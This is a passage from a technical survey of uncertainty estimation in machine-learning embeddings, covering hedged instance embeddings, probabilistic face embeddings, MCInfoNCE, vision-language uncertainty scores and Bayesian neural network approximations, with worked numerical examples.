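HIB does not compute quite the same quantity in training as in use. The training loss takes the logarithm of each sampled pair's match probability and then averages. In use, the system averages the probabilities themselves. Jensen's inequality relates the two. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average:

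$$\mathbb{E}[\log p] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}[p]$$

The prediction term of the training loss is always at least as large as the NLL of the probability that the system reports, so lowering the term lowers an upper bound on that NLL. But the bound can be far above the NLL itself. For example, when the hedged image and a clean 17 match, the prediction term is the average of 0.0025 and 6.0025, or 3.00, although the reported probability of 0.5 has an NLL of only 0.69.

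This difference affects which representation gives the lowest training loss. The next table gives the average prediction loss for each way of representing the half-covered image, which is equally likely to be a 17 or a 47. The first two columns of numbers are for comparisons with a clean 17 or 47, and the last two for comparisons with a second half-covered image.

| Representation | Clean: average of logs | Clean: log of average | Half-covered: average of logs | Half-covered: log of average |
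|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point on the 17 cluster | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Point midway | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Half on each cluster | 3.00 | 0.69 | 3.00 | 0.69 |

If the loss used the logarithm of the average, hedging would be the best choice overall. HIB's published loss instead uses the average of the logarithms, under which the midpoint is better against clean images and no worse against half-covered ones. Because this is a plain average over an image's samples, moving every sample to the single best position can never raise the loss if all the other images stay where they are. Only the KL penalty favours spreading a distribution out. This fits Alemi and colleagues' observation that the variances shrank towards zero when they removed the penalty.

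When Chun, Oh and colleagues (2021) extended HIB to matching photographs with captions in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, they moved the logarithm in the loss outside the average. They worked out that, for a matching pair of inputs, training then gives most of the weight to pairs of samples that are already close together and very little to distant ones. If the half-covered image turns out to be a 17, its samples on the 17 cluster already account for the match, so training hardly moves the ones on the 47 cluster. A distribution can therefore keep samples in several places without raising the loss much, as long as some of them are right. Chun and colleagues still kept the KL penalty to stop the variances from collapsing.

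Oh and colleagues' networks learned to give ambiguous images wide distributions, even with the logarithm inside the average. A plausible explanation is that the network narrows a distribution only where the improvement in prediction outweighs the penalty. In a crowded embedding, a clean image of 17 needs a precise position, or the system will confuse it with its neighbours. When an image could be any of several neighbouring numbers, spreading its samples among them hurts prediction little, so even a small penalty can keep its distribution wide.

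### Self-mismatch

HIB's uncertainty score comes from comparing an image with itself. Self-mismatch, written $\eta$, is the probability that two samples drawn independently from one image's distribution do not match:

$$\eta(x) = 1 - p(m \mid x, x)$$

A clean 17 with a very narrow distribution has a self-mismatch of about 0.0025, the lowest value possible with $b = 6$. The half-covered image has a self-mismatch of 0.5 with a hedged embedding, because its two samples fall on different clusters half the time. Either kind of point embedding gives the same image the minimum of 0.0025, even the midpoint, which gave correct match probabilities with clean images.

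A simpler score is the size of the distribution. Chun and colleagues multiply the variances together to measure its volume. That works for a single Gaussian, but a mixture of two very narrow Gaussians has little volume however far apart they are. Self-mismatch increases with the distance between them. It also depends on $a$ and $b$, so spread counts as uncertainty only if it is large enough to change whether two samples match.

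Self-mismatch differs from the probability that the system's best guess is wrong. Suppose the visible part of the digit makes 17 nine times as likely as 47, and the distribution puts 90% of its mass on the 17 cluster and 10% on the 47 cluster. Guessing "17" is wrong 10% of the time, but two samples fall on different clusters with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, which gives a self-mismatch of 0.18. This value correctly predicts how often two independent images that look like this one would show different numbers. An engineer who wants the chance of a wrong identification would have to convert it first.

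### Tests on covered digits

To test HIB on images with a controlled amount of ambiguity, Oh and colleagues created N-digit MNIST, which places handwritten digits from MNIST side by side to form longer numbers. Each number is a separate class, so there are 100 two-digit classes and 1,000 three-digit classes. They made corrupted versions by covering parts of the digits.

The researchers compared hedged instance embeddings (HIB) with ordinary point embeddings on two tasks. In verification, the system judges whether two images show the same number. The researchers scored this task by average precision. To calculate it, they sorted all the pairs from the most to the least probable match, found the fraction of true matches among the pairs up to and including each true match, and averaged these fractions. In identification, the system labels a query image by finding its nearest neighbours in a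 gallery of labelled images.

On corrupted two-digit images with a two-dimensional embedding, HIB raised average precision from 0.880 to 0.907. It raised identification accuracy much more, from 58.3% to 76.0%, which removed about two-fifths of the errors.

The identification result comes from a test with clean query images and a corrupted gallery. When Oh and colleagues used corrupted queries, accuracy rose only from 43.5% to 49.9%. The worked example suggests why the gain shrank. Suppose the query is a clean 17, and the gallery contains another 17 and a half-covered 47 that could pass for a 17. A point embedding that puts the half-covered image on the 17 cluster gives both gallery images a match probability of 0.9975, so the wrong one may rank first. HIB gives the half-covered image only 0.5, so the true 17 ranks first. But if the query itself is half-covered, hedging cannot recover the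 hidden digit, and the system still has to name one number.

The first test resembles a security system that compares a sharp new photograph with a gallery of poor ones. The improvement was about a third as large in the second test, which is closer to the task of a car that has to recognize a partly hidden pedestrian.

On clean three-digit images, with embeddings in three dimensions, identification accuracy was 77.0% for HIB and 79.5% for the point embedding. Some loss would not be surprising, since clean images have little ambiguity to represent and the penalty still discourages precise positions. But the loss depended on how the system turned the neighbours' labels into an answer. When it chose the most common label, both methods were right 87.3% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that hedging harms performance on clean images.

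The embeddings in these experiments were very small, whereas face-recognition embeddings commonly have 100 dimensions or more. Two dimensions leave little room for 100 numbers, let alone 1,000, so the clusters are crowded and a misplaced point is likely to land in the wrong cluster. The network was also shallow. The digit experiments cannot show whether a deeper network with more dimensions would separate the numbers well enough to make a point embedding more competitive, or would use the extra room to represent ambiguity better.

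### Whether self-mismatch tracks accuracy

A useful uncertainty score should be high for images the system gets wrong. Oh and colleagues tested whether self-mismatch meets this standard by measuring its rank correlation with performance. The correlation is perfect if accuracy always falls as self-mismatch rises, and near zero if the two have no consistent relation. On N-digit MNIST, the system tended to perform worse on images with higher self-mismatch, in both verification and identification.

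They also trained HIB with $\beta = 0$ to see whether this relation depended on the penalty. For three-digit images in three dimensions, the correlation between self-mismatch and identification accuracy collapsed, as the analysis of the loss would predict, since only the penalty favours a spread-out distribution. The correlation with verification performance and the correlations for two-digit images did not collapse in the same way. The penalty therefore matters in at least one setting, but self-mismatch can carry some information without it, possibly because training stops before the variances have shrunk completely.

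Oh and colleagues also trained HIB to recognize individual pets in real photographs. Gallagher (2019), one of HIB's authors, reports in the slides *Embeddings and Uncertainty* that this version had a 20-dimensional embedding and used a slimmed-down MobileNet, a type of network designed for phones. The correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was 0.995.

A correlation that high must describe averages over many comparisons, because each comparison is either right or wrong and no score could predict individual results that well. It shows that accuracy fell steadily as uncertainty rose across the test set, not that self-mismatch could identify nearly every mistake. Still, the pet test is the best evidence that the score works outside artificial images of digits.

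None of these tests measured calibration error. Rank correlation and average precision, like AUROC, depend only on the order of the scores. Oh and colleagues therefore showed that HIB ranks images and pairs usefully, but they did not show that its match probabilities are calibrated.

Most of the uses Gallagher lists need only a ranking. For example, a system could pick the video frames that identify a person most reliably, or avoid running a model that needs a lot of computation on images that are too uncertain.

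A small experiment with a related classifier gives some reason to expect HIB to be well calibrated. In *Uncertainty in the Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and Dillon (2018) trained two networks to classify small pictures of clothing, one with the bottleneck and one without. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, at 92.8% and 92.9%. The ordinary network was overconfident, and the bottleneck network's reliability diagram was closer to the diagonal. However, the experiment covered only one design on one dataset, and its networks classified single images, while HIB judges whether two images match.

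### Unfamiliar images and large galleries

Self-mismatch mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, such as the doubt caused by a covered digit. Oh and colleagues found that it could only weakly detect classes absent from training. The method itself has this limit, because the network learns from the training pairs which images should have wide distributions, and the loss does not constrain the distributions it outputs for other images. A network trained on numbers may give a picture of a shoe a narrow distribution inside a cluster, and the picture's self-mismatch would then be low.

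The KL penalty may be a better signal for unfamiliar images. In the clothing experiment, Alemi and colleagues used each image's KL divergence from the reference to separate clothing from handwritten digits, with an AUROC of 92.7%. The entropy of the ordinary network's predictions reached 73.2%, or 88.9% after dividing the logits by a temperature of 100. On upside-down clothing, the ordinary network with that temperature did slightly better than the KL score (92.1% against 89.7%).

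Alemi and colleagues let the network learn its reference distribution, a mixture of 200 Gaussians that followed the shape of the training data. HIB's reference is a single Gaussian centred on the origin. The embedding of an unfamiliar image could still be close to it, so the result may not apply to HIB. Gallagher's slides list this kind of uncertainty among the open questions.

Matching uncertain embeddings at scale is another of Gallagher's open questions. Searching a gallery of a million images takes a million distance calculations with point embeddings, but 64 million with HIB using eight samples per image. Chun and colleagues describe a shortcut that compares only the means, which takes as many calculations as point embeddings but ignores the spread. If the half-covered image's Gaussian is centred midway between 17 and 47, its mean again matches the mean of a second such image with probability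 0.9975.

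## Later probabilistic embeddings and tests of their uncertainty

Getting uncertainty from HIB requires training the whole embedding network with HIB's loss, even if a good network for the task already exists. Shi and Jain (2019), in *Probabilistic Face Embeddings*, avoided this for face recognition by leaving an existing network unchanged and training a small second network to estimate the spread.

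### Adding a variance to a frozen face model

Shi and Jain first tested what an ordinary face network does with photographs it cannot recognize. They gradually blurred, covered or added noise to sharp photographs of many people and measured the cosine similarity of the embeddings, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. As the damage increased, the similarity between a photograph and its own damaged version fell to 0, while the similarity between damaged photographs of different people rose to 1. The network put all unrecognizable faces in roughly the same place, so it would confidently match two unrecognizable strangers. A point embedding makes the same error with two half-covered digits whose embeddings both lie midway between 17 and 47.

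In a probabilistic face embedding (PFE), the original embedding becomes the mean of a Gaussian, and the second network outputs a variance for each dimension. PFE compares two photographs by their mutual likelihood score, which is the log of the probability density that both have the same true position:

$$s(x_1, x_2) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{D}\left(\frac{(\mu_{1l}-\mu_{2l})^2}{\sigma_{1l}^2+\sigma_{2l}^2} + \ln\bigl(\sigma_{1l}^2+\sigma_{2l}^2\bigr)\right) - \frac{D}{2}\ln 2\pi$$

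Here $\mu_{1l}$ and $\sigma_{1l}^2$ are the mean and variance of the first photograph in dimension $l$, and $D$ is the number of dimensions. The first term in the sum divides the squared distance by the total variance, so a difference counts for less where either photograph is uncertain. The second term lowers the score when the total variance is large.

Suppose a sharp photograph has a variance of 0.01 and a blurred one has a variance of 1. In one dimension, leaving out the constant, the scores are:

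| Pair | Distance between means | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two sharp photographs | 0.1 | 1.71 |
| Two sharp photographs | 1 | −23.0 |
| One sharp, one blurred | 1 | −0.50 |
| Two blurred photographs | 0 | −0.35 |

Two blurred photographs embedded at exactly the same point get a lower match score than two sharp ones embedded slightly apart, whereas a point embedding would rank the pairs in the opposite order. A distance of 1 practically rules out a match between two sharp photographs but is only weak evidence against a match when one is blurred.

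The second network trains on pairs of photographs of the same person, adjusting the variances to maximize each pair's score. In each dimension, the score is highest when the sum of the two variances equals the squared distance between the means. The network therefore learns to predict how far a photograph of a given quality usually is from others of the same person. Unlike HIB, it never trains on pairs of different people, so the variance cannot reflect how close the nearest photograph of someone else is.

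PFE can also combine several photographs of one person. It averages their means, weighting each by one over its variance. If two photographs have variances of 1 and 4, they get weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the combined variance is 0.8. This calculation assumes the photographs are independent, but neighbouring video frames are not. In practice, Shi and Jain therefore use the smallest variance in each dimension as the combined variance.

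In tests with four existing networks on four face collections, PFE improved accuracy in all 16 combinations, by 0.1 to 4.0 percentage points. The gain was much larger on a difficult collection of photographs and video frames called IJB-C. With the system set to accept only one false match in 100,000, the original network recognized 70.1% of true matches. Using the variances to combine images raised this to 83.1%, and using them for matching as well raised it to 89.6%.

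On MegaFace, PFE was slightly worse than the original network (79.0% against 79.4% in identification). Shi and Jain point out that all of MegaFace's query photographs are high quality, so the errors that PFE corrects do not arise there. HIB similarly gained most on corrupted images.

Shi and Jain also used the variances to decide which photographs to reject. Removing the most uncertain photographs improved accuracy on the rest more than removing those with the lowest scores from a face detector. PFE had an advantage in this comparison because its second network was trained on the embeddings of the network being tested, and the face detector was not.

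These tests show that the variances are useful but do not establish that they are the right size. Chen, Lv and Yi (2021), in *Fast and Reliable Probabilistic Face Embeddings in the Wild*, report that PFE tends to be overconfident and that its variances can differ so much between images that they dominate the score. Their version penalizes variances far from the average and also trains on pairs of photographs of different people. It uses one variance per photograph instead of one per dimension, which allows matching against large galleries with fast matrix multiplication.

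The mutual likelihood score is also not a match probability, since it can take any positive or negative value. In *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022) note that earlier work on PFEs had not used the variances to estimate confidence in the decision that two faces match.

### Measuring how much two distributions overlap

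As Chen and colleagues note, the mutual likelihood score is the same measure as the expected likelihood kernel (ELK), which researchers had already used to compare distributions for words. The kernel multiplies the two distributions at every position and adds up the results, and the mutual likelihood score is its logarithm:

$$\text{ELK}(x_1, x_2) = \int p(z \mid x_1)\, p(z \mid x_2)\, dz$$

HIB also averages over both distributions, but it gives each pair of positions a match probability that falls gradually with distance. ELK counts only the density at identical positions, so it does not need HIB's constants $a$ and $b$. It also has an exact formula for Gaussians, which removes the need for HIB's 64 pairs of samples.

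The kernel can in principle handle an image that could be a 17 or a 47. If the image's embedding has half its mass on each of two narrow clusters, it overlaps with a clean 17 half as much as two clean 17s overlap with each other. Two such ambiguous images also overlap half as much as two clean 17s, with a quarter coming from each cluster. HIB likewise gives both pairs a match probability of 0.5. However, PFE uses a single Gaussian for each image, which represents two separate clusters poorly.

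### MCInfoNCE and its theorem

In *Probabilistic Contrastive Learning Recovers the Correct Aleatoric Uncertainty of Ambiguous Inputs*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Oh (2023) prove that training with a new loss called MCInfoNCE leads to the right spread. Neither HIB nor PFE comes with such a proof.

It builds on InfoNCE, a widely used loss that trains a network to pick out the image that matches a reference from a group of images that do not. All embeddings lie on a sphere, where the product $z^\top z^+$ is the cosine similarity of the reference $z$ and the matching image $z^+$. MCInfoNCE gives each image a distribution on the sphere, draws samples from these distributions, and takes the logarithm of the average result:

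$$L = -\log\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M\, w(z, z^+)}{w(z, z^+) + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w(z, z_m^-)}\right], \qquad w(u, v) = \exp(\kappa_{\text{pos}}\, u^\top v)$$

The $z_m^-$ are samples from the $M$ non-matching images, and $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$ sets how close two positions must be to count as matching. As in Chun and colleagues' extension of HIB, the logarithm is outside the average, so hedging can improve the objective even without a KL penalty.

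The distribution is a von Mises–Fisher (vMF) distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian. It has a centre $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which measures certainty. The higher $\kappa$ is, the more tightly the distribution is concentrated around $\mu$.

Kirchhof and colleagues assume that every image comes from a hidden vector that describes its content. A blurred or cropped image could have come from many vectors, and the distribution over these is called its true posterior. Their theorem states that a network that minimizes the loss recovers every image's true posterior, up to one rotation of the whole sphere. The rotation is harmless because it leaves all distances unchanged. The theorem requires that:

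- every true posterior is a vMF distribution, and the network also outputs vMF distributions
- the hidden vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, and so are the network's distributions when averaged over all images
- matching images have hidden vectors drawn from a vMF distribution around the reference, with a known $\kappa_{\text{pos}}$, and the other images are drawn at random
- training reaches the lowest possible loss, with an unlimited number of non-matching images.

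The proof has three steps. The first shows that the loss is lowest when the network gives every pair of images its true chance of being a match. The second shows that this chance depends only on the two concentrations and the cosine similarity of the two centres.

The last step recovers the concentrations and similarities. When the network compares an image with itself, the similarity is 1 and both concentrations are equal. The match chance then depends only on the concentration and always rises as the concentration rises, so a correct match chance implies a correct concentration. Once the concentrations are correct, the match chance between two different images depends only on the similarity of their centres, so the similarities must also be correct. This determines the centres' positions on the sphere up to a rotation or reflection. HIB's self-mismatch also relies on comparing an image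 with itself.

The first assumption excludes the half-covered digit, because a vMF distribution has one peak and an image that could show either 17 or 47 needs two. Kirchhof and colleagues say the first step of the proof still holds for such images, but the other two steps would need to be extended. They argue that one peak is enough for most blurred or low-resolution images, because the possible contents of such an image usually resemble each other.

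### A simulation with known answers

The true posterior is unknown for real images, so Kirchhof and colleagues built a simulation with known posteriors. Two randomly initialized networks set the centre of each input's posterior on a ten-dimensional sphere and its concentration between 16 and 32. The researchers generated matching and non-matching inputs from these posteriors, trained new networks on them with three losses, and compared the predicted posteriors with the true ones on 10,000 inputs.

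| Loss | Rank correlation, similarity of centres | Rank correlation, certainty | Typical error in certainty (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIB | 0.82 | −0.02 | about 10¹⁴ |
| ELK | 1.00 | 0.92 | 21.7 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.99 | 0.82 | 6.2 |

HIB placed the centres reasonably well, but its certainty estimates were unrelated to the true values. ELK ranked the inputs by certainty better than MCInfoNCE did, even though the theorem does not cover ELK.

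MCInfoNCE recovered the order of the certainties much better than their size, and the two must be judged separately, as with AUROC and calibration. The true concentrations all lie between 16 and 32, so a constant guess of 24 would never be off by more than 8. ELK's typical error of 21.7 is far worse than that, and MCInfoNCE's error of 6.2 is not clearly better than the constant guess. The researchers also helped the network by scaling its initial outputs to the same range as the true values.

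The errors were larger for clearer inputs. With true concentrations between 64 and 128, MCInfoNCE was strongly overconfident, with a typical error of 125, and the rank correlation fell to 0.64. Kirchhof and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of samples (512 per input in these experiments), which biases the loss estimate. In the standard setting, 4 samples were enough for a rank correlation of 0.77.

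They also tested cases that violated some of the theorem's assumptions. When the true posteriors were not vMF, the rank correlation for spread fell only from 0.75 to 0.70 for Gaussian posteriors and 0.66 for Laplace. It stayed above 0.6 when the embedding had between 8 and 32 dimensions instead of the correct 10. Performance dropped considerably when both the true space and the embedding had 40 or more dimensions. The researchers attribute this to how the simulation generates training pairs, because the other losses also performed worse, but embeddings used in practice are often at least that large.

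### Human disagreement and cropped images

The same researchers then turned to CIFAR-10H, which contains 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, each labelled by about 50 people. If a photograph is ambiguous, the labels should disagree, so a good uncertainty score should be higher where people disagree more. They also cropped photographs to as little as a quarter of their width and height, on the assumption that a smaller crop leaves more doubt about the content. The rank correlations on test images were:

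| Loss | Human disagreement | Amount of cropping |
|---|---|---|
| HIB | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| ELK | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| MCInfoNCE | 0.29 | 0.68 |

HIB did as well as MCInfoNCE here, and ELK came last, although it was best in the simulation. None of the methods tracked human disagreement closely. The cropping figures are much higher, perhaps partly because Kirchhof and colleagues chose when to stop training by how well certainty tracked cropping on separate images.

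Trained with one ordinary label per photograph, without the disagreeing labels, MCInfoNCE still reached 0.28 on disagreement and 0.69 on cropping. Its embeddings were no worse than those of ordinary InfoNCE. The nearest neighbour of a test photograph showed the same class 86.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for InfoNCE.

HIB's two results can both be correct because the experiments computed certainty in different ways. In the simulation, the certainty was 1 + *e*ˣ, where *x* was the output of a separate network, so it could grow without limit. HIB's error of about 10¹⁴ shows that the certainty became extremely large in at least one run, which shrank the distributions almost to points. On CIFAR-10H, the certainty was the length of the embedding vector before the network scaled it to the sphere. This length is much less likely to grow so large, and it can carry information about an image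 without being trained to, because image networks tend to give shorter vectors to inputs with few familiar features.

Part of HIB's CIFAR-10H result may therefore come from the pretrained network rather than from HIB's loss. That can't be the whole explanation, because ELK used the same kind of vector length and did worse. The tasks also differed in difficulty. The true concentrations in the simulation varied by at most a factor of two, while the smallest crops removed about 94% of a photograph. A score can reflect such a large loss of information without reflecting finer differences.

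Kirchhof and colleagues also modified HIB for these experiments. They moved it to the sphere, replaced Gaussians with vMF distributions, and set $a$ and $b$ by searching over fixed values instead of learning them. They removed the KL penalty because the other losses received no prior information about the spread. The penalty stops distributions from shrinking to points, and Oh and colleagues had found that removing it could destroy the correlation between self-mismatch and accuracy. The simulation is therefore good evidence that HIB's loss can fail without the penalty, but weak evidence about HIB as published. HIB's first author, Seong Joon Oh, co-wrote the study, so one of HIB's inventors was involved in the adaptation, although the study's own proposed method was MCInfoNCE.

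### Uncertainty about unfamiliar classes

Embeddings are useful partly because they transfer. A network trained on ImageNet can often group bird species it never saw, so an engineer with bird photographs does not have to start from scratch. *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023), which Oh also co-authored, tested whether uncertainty estimates transfer in the same way. The title stands for "uncertainty-aware representation learning".

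Eleven methods were trained on ImageNet and then tested, without further training, on images of bird species, car models and products from online shops. The methods included HIB, ELK, MCInfoNCE, an ordinary classifier, and several that approximate Bayesian inference, such as ensembles and dropout. Each ran on two network designs, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer (ViT).

The test finds each image's nearest neighbour in the embedding space and counts the image's embedding as correct if both images show the same class. Recall@1 is the share of embeddings that are correct. R-AUROC is the AUROC for telling incorrect embeddings from correct ones by their uncertainty. Suppose three correct embeddings have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and one incorrect embedding has an uncertainty of 0.5. The incorrect embedding is more uncertain than two of the three correct ones, so the R-AUROC is about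 0.67.

Kirchhof and colleagues chose a ranking measure because the probability of an error depends on the task, which is not yet specified when a network is pretrained. The same bird photograph, for example, is harder to classify among 200 species than among 5. An engineer can convert the ranking into probabilities once labelled data for the task are available.

MCInfoNCE had the best average R-AUROC at 0.569, followed by loss prediction at 0.568. Loss prediction trains an ordinary classifier together with a small extra network that estimates the classifier's loss on each image. A ResNet trained directly on the target classes scored 0.68, so the best transferred uncertainty covered less than two-fifths of the distance between guessing (0.5) and this reference. The transferred scores may be somewhat high, since the researchers chose each method's settings using other classes from the same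 three collections. The embeddings transferred much better than the uncertainty estimates. The best ResNet trained only on ImageNet reached a Recall@1 of 0.48, compared with 0.54 after training on the target classes.

How well a network estimated its uncertainty on ImageNet did not predict how well it did so on the new classes. Most networks scored above 0.7 on ImageNet, but the rank correlation between their scores there and on the new collections was 0.09. An engineer who tests a pretrained network's uncertainty estimates on familiar images may therefore learn almost nothing about how good they will be on unfamiliar ones.

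Kirchhof and colleagues found a simpler test more informative. They measured how often a network gave a cropped ImageNet photograph a higher uncertainty than the original, and this had a rank correlation of 0.54 with R-AUROC on the new classes. They suggest that recognizing lost information is a more general skill than judging a fixed set of classes. On five further collections with several labels per image, networks with a higher R-AUROC also tended to be more uncertain where people disagreed, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

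Some methods had to give up accuracy for better uncertainty estimates. When the researchers chose HIB's settings on the ViT by R-AUROC instead of Recall@1, R-AUROC rose by only 0.01 while Recall@1 fell by 0.21. Comparing only these two best settings probably exaggerates the conflict, because the two scores tended to rise together across all the settings tried for HIB on the ViT. The correlation between the scores was negative in 15 of the 22 combinations of method and network, but MCInfoNCE and loss prediction did comparatively well on both.

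The URL version of HIB differed even more from the original. It again left out the KL penalty, and it changed the loss for pairs that do not match from $-\log(1-p)$ to $+\log p$, which made training more stable. The change also means that the loss is no longer a proper score. Suppose matching pairs have 30% of the weight among pairs that look a certain way. The original loss is then lowest at a match probability of 0.3, but the new one is

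$$-0.3\log p + 0.7\log p = 0.4\log p$$

which keeps falling as $p$ approaches 0. This pushes every match probability towards 0 or 1. Because URL scored the spread of each distribution and not the match probabilities, the effect on HIB's results is unclear, but they may not represent the original method well.

MCInfoNCE also changed in URL, where the formula averages the loss over 16 samples and so puts the logarithm inside the average. The theorem covers only the version with the logarithm outside, so MCInfoNCE's success in URL does not directly confirm the theorem.

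URL used only ImageNet images for training. In his thesis, *Uncertainties of Latent Representations in Computer Vision* (2024), Kirchhof describes a larger effort that added small uncertainty modules to large pretrained vision models. He reports that their estimates transfer to new datasets without further training. In one illustration, dog photographs from a dataset the modules had not seen get higher uncertainty when little of the animal is recognizable.

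### Matching images with text

Models such as CLIP, which embed both images and text, learn from much more varied data than ImageNet. Their data is also ambiguous in a way that better image quality would not fix, because one caption can fit many images, as "a pet" fits both a cat and a dog.

Chun and colleagues extended HIB to photographs and captions with PCME, which represents both as distributions. *GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes PCME as the first in a line of methods, including PCME++ and ProLIP, that learn the distributions while training the networks themselves. ProLIP does this during pretraining, which requires an internet-scale dataset and a great deal of computation.

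A second group of methods follows PFE's approach and adds uncertainty to an already trained model. ProbVLM fits a bell-shaped distribution around each embedding, which puts some probability on positions that no embedding can have. AsymVLM avoids this by keeping its distribution on the sphere where CLIP's embeddings lie. Both methods' distributions have a single peak, so they fit poorly when a caption matches two quite different groups of images.

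GeoFlowVLM instead learns how often image and text embeddings occur together. From this it can estimate $p(e_I)$, the density of image embeddings in general, and $p(e_I \mid e_T)$, their density given a particular caption. Its aleatoric score for a caption is

$$u(e_T) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{e_I \sim p(e_I \mid e_T)}\left[\log \frac{p(e_I \mid e_T)}{p(e_I)}\right]$$

If a caption fits half of all images equally well, it doubles the density of those images, and the score is −log 2, or −0.69. If it fits one image in a thousand, the score is −6.9. A caption that gives no information about the image scores 0, the highest possible uncertainty. The score also works when the matching images form any number of separate groups, as they can for "a pet".

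Nautiyal and colleagues tested GeoFlowVLM's uncertainty score in 16 settings, combining four collections, two models (CLIP and the similar SigLIP) and two search directions (images by caption and captions by image). It was the only score for which retrieval accuracy fell as uncertainty rose in all 16. Like URL's test, this one measures ranking, but the two results are not comparable because the tasks and measures differ.

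GeoFlowVLM also has an epistemic score, which is high when an image and its predicted class are an unusual combination relative to the data used to fit the densities. When the system could decline to answer on uncertain images, this score beat REPVLM, an earlier density-based method, in all ten combinations of model and image collection, and gave the highest accuracy of all the methods in seven.

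In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) compared how well different scores detect classification errors on five image collections. The earlier methods ProbVLM, PCME++, ProLIP and BayesVLM, which approximates Bayesian inference, often did worse than the model's highest softmax probability, which takes no extra computation. Lin and colleagues point out that these methods had other aims, such as better accuracy or calibration, and that they measure the uncertainty of a match between image and text. This match can be ambiguous even when the classifier is right, since a photograph of a dog also fits "a pet".

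ICPE does not use text to estimate the spread of each class. It reduces the embeddings of labelled images to 128 dimensions and fits a Gaussian to each class. A new image is suspect if it lies far from the other images of its predicted class, and the final score averages this evidence with the softmax probability. ICPE improved AUROC by between 4% and 23% over the next best method, and it worked well with as few as ten labelled images per class.

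ICPE outperforms the other methods partly because it uses those labelled images, which ProbVLM and ProLIP do not use. Its task is easier than the one in URL, where the network gets no examples of the new classes. But for an engineer who can label ten images of each class, ICPE is easy to adopt, since it requires no training and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

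## Approximating a Bayesian network

A probabilistic embedding represents uncertainty about an image, but the network that computes it has one fixed set of weights. Other sets of weights may fit the training images equally well and still make different predictions for a new image. A Bayesian neural network therefore keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Deep networks are too large for exact averaging, so researchers use approximations, which differ in the computing resources they need and in what they leave out.

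### The predictive integral

The engineer starts with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before any training. Bayes' rule combines it with the training data $D$ to give the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w')\,p(w')\,dw'}$$

The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels, so the posterior favours weights that fit the data. The prediction for a new input $x$ is an average over the posterior:

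$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose a neural network that classifies camera images has only three plausible settings of its weights, with posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These settings give probabilities of 0.95, 0.6 and 0.3 that a pale shape at the roadside is a bag. The Bayesian prediction is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 0.72. Using only the most probable setting would give 0.95.

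Ordinary training roughly finds the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger et al., 2021) explains that minimizing the negative log-likelihood (NLL) with weight decay amounts to looking for this peak under a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) explain in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that nobody can compute the average exactly for a deep network, because the network has too many weights and its formula does not allow exact integration. A numerical grid is impractical too, since trying ten values for each of a million weights would mean evaluating 10^1,000,000 networks. The posterior also has many separate peaks, partly because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

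Practical methods therefore average over a small number $S$ of weight settings:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

They differ mainly in how they choose the settings $w_s$.

### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(w)$ and makes the two as similar as possible. In Blundell and colleagues' version, Bayes by Backprop, each weight has its own Gaussian with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Training minimizes

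$$\text{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(D \mid w)\bigr]$$

The first term keeps the distribution close to the prior, and the second rewards fitting the data. Minimizing their sum also minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between $q$ and the true posterior. The hedged instance embedding (HIB) loss has the same two parts, but its distributions describe the positions of images.

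At each training step, the algorithm samples every weight with the reparameterization trick, as HIB does for positions, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to reduce the loss. The method doubles the number of parameters. To make a prediction, the system samples several networks and averages their outputs.

A separate Gaussian for each weight cannot represent how the weights depend on each other. Suppose the training images determine the sum of two weights but barely constrain their difference. In the true posterior, each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is −0.99. The best pair of independent Gaussians has standard deviations of 0.14, which gives the difference between the weights a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 2.0. If the answer for a new image depends on that difference, the approximation understates the uncertainty tenfold.

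Variational inference also requires a new training procedure. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) note in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* that it works well for moderately sized networks but makes larger architectures, such as deep residual networks, difficult to train.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Many engineers already train with dropout, which reduces overfitting by setting a random selection of a network's units to zero for each training image. They normally switch it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on. The system runs the same image through the network $T$ times, with different units set to zero each time, and averages the results. The variation between the runs indicates the model's uncertainty.

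This method works on any network trained with dropout and adds no parameters. It takes $T$ times as much computation per prediction, although the runs can happen in parallel.

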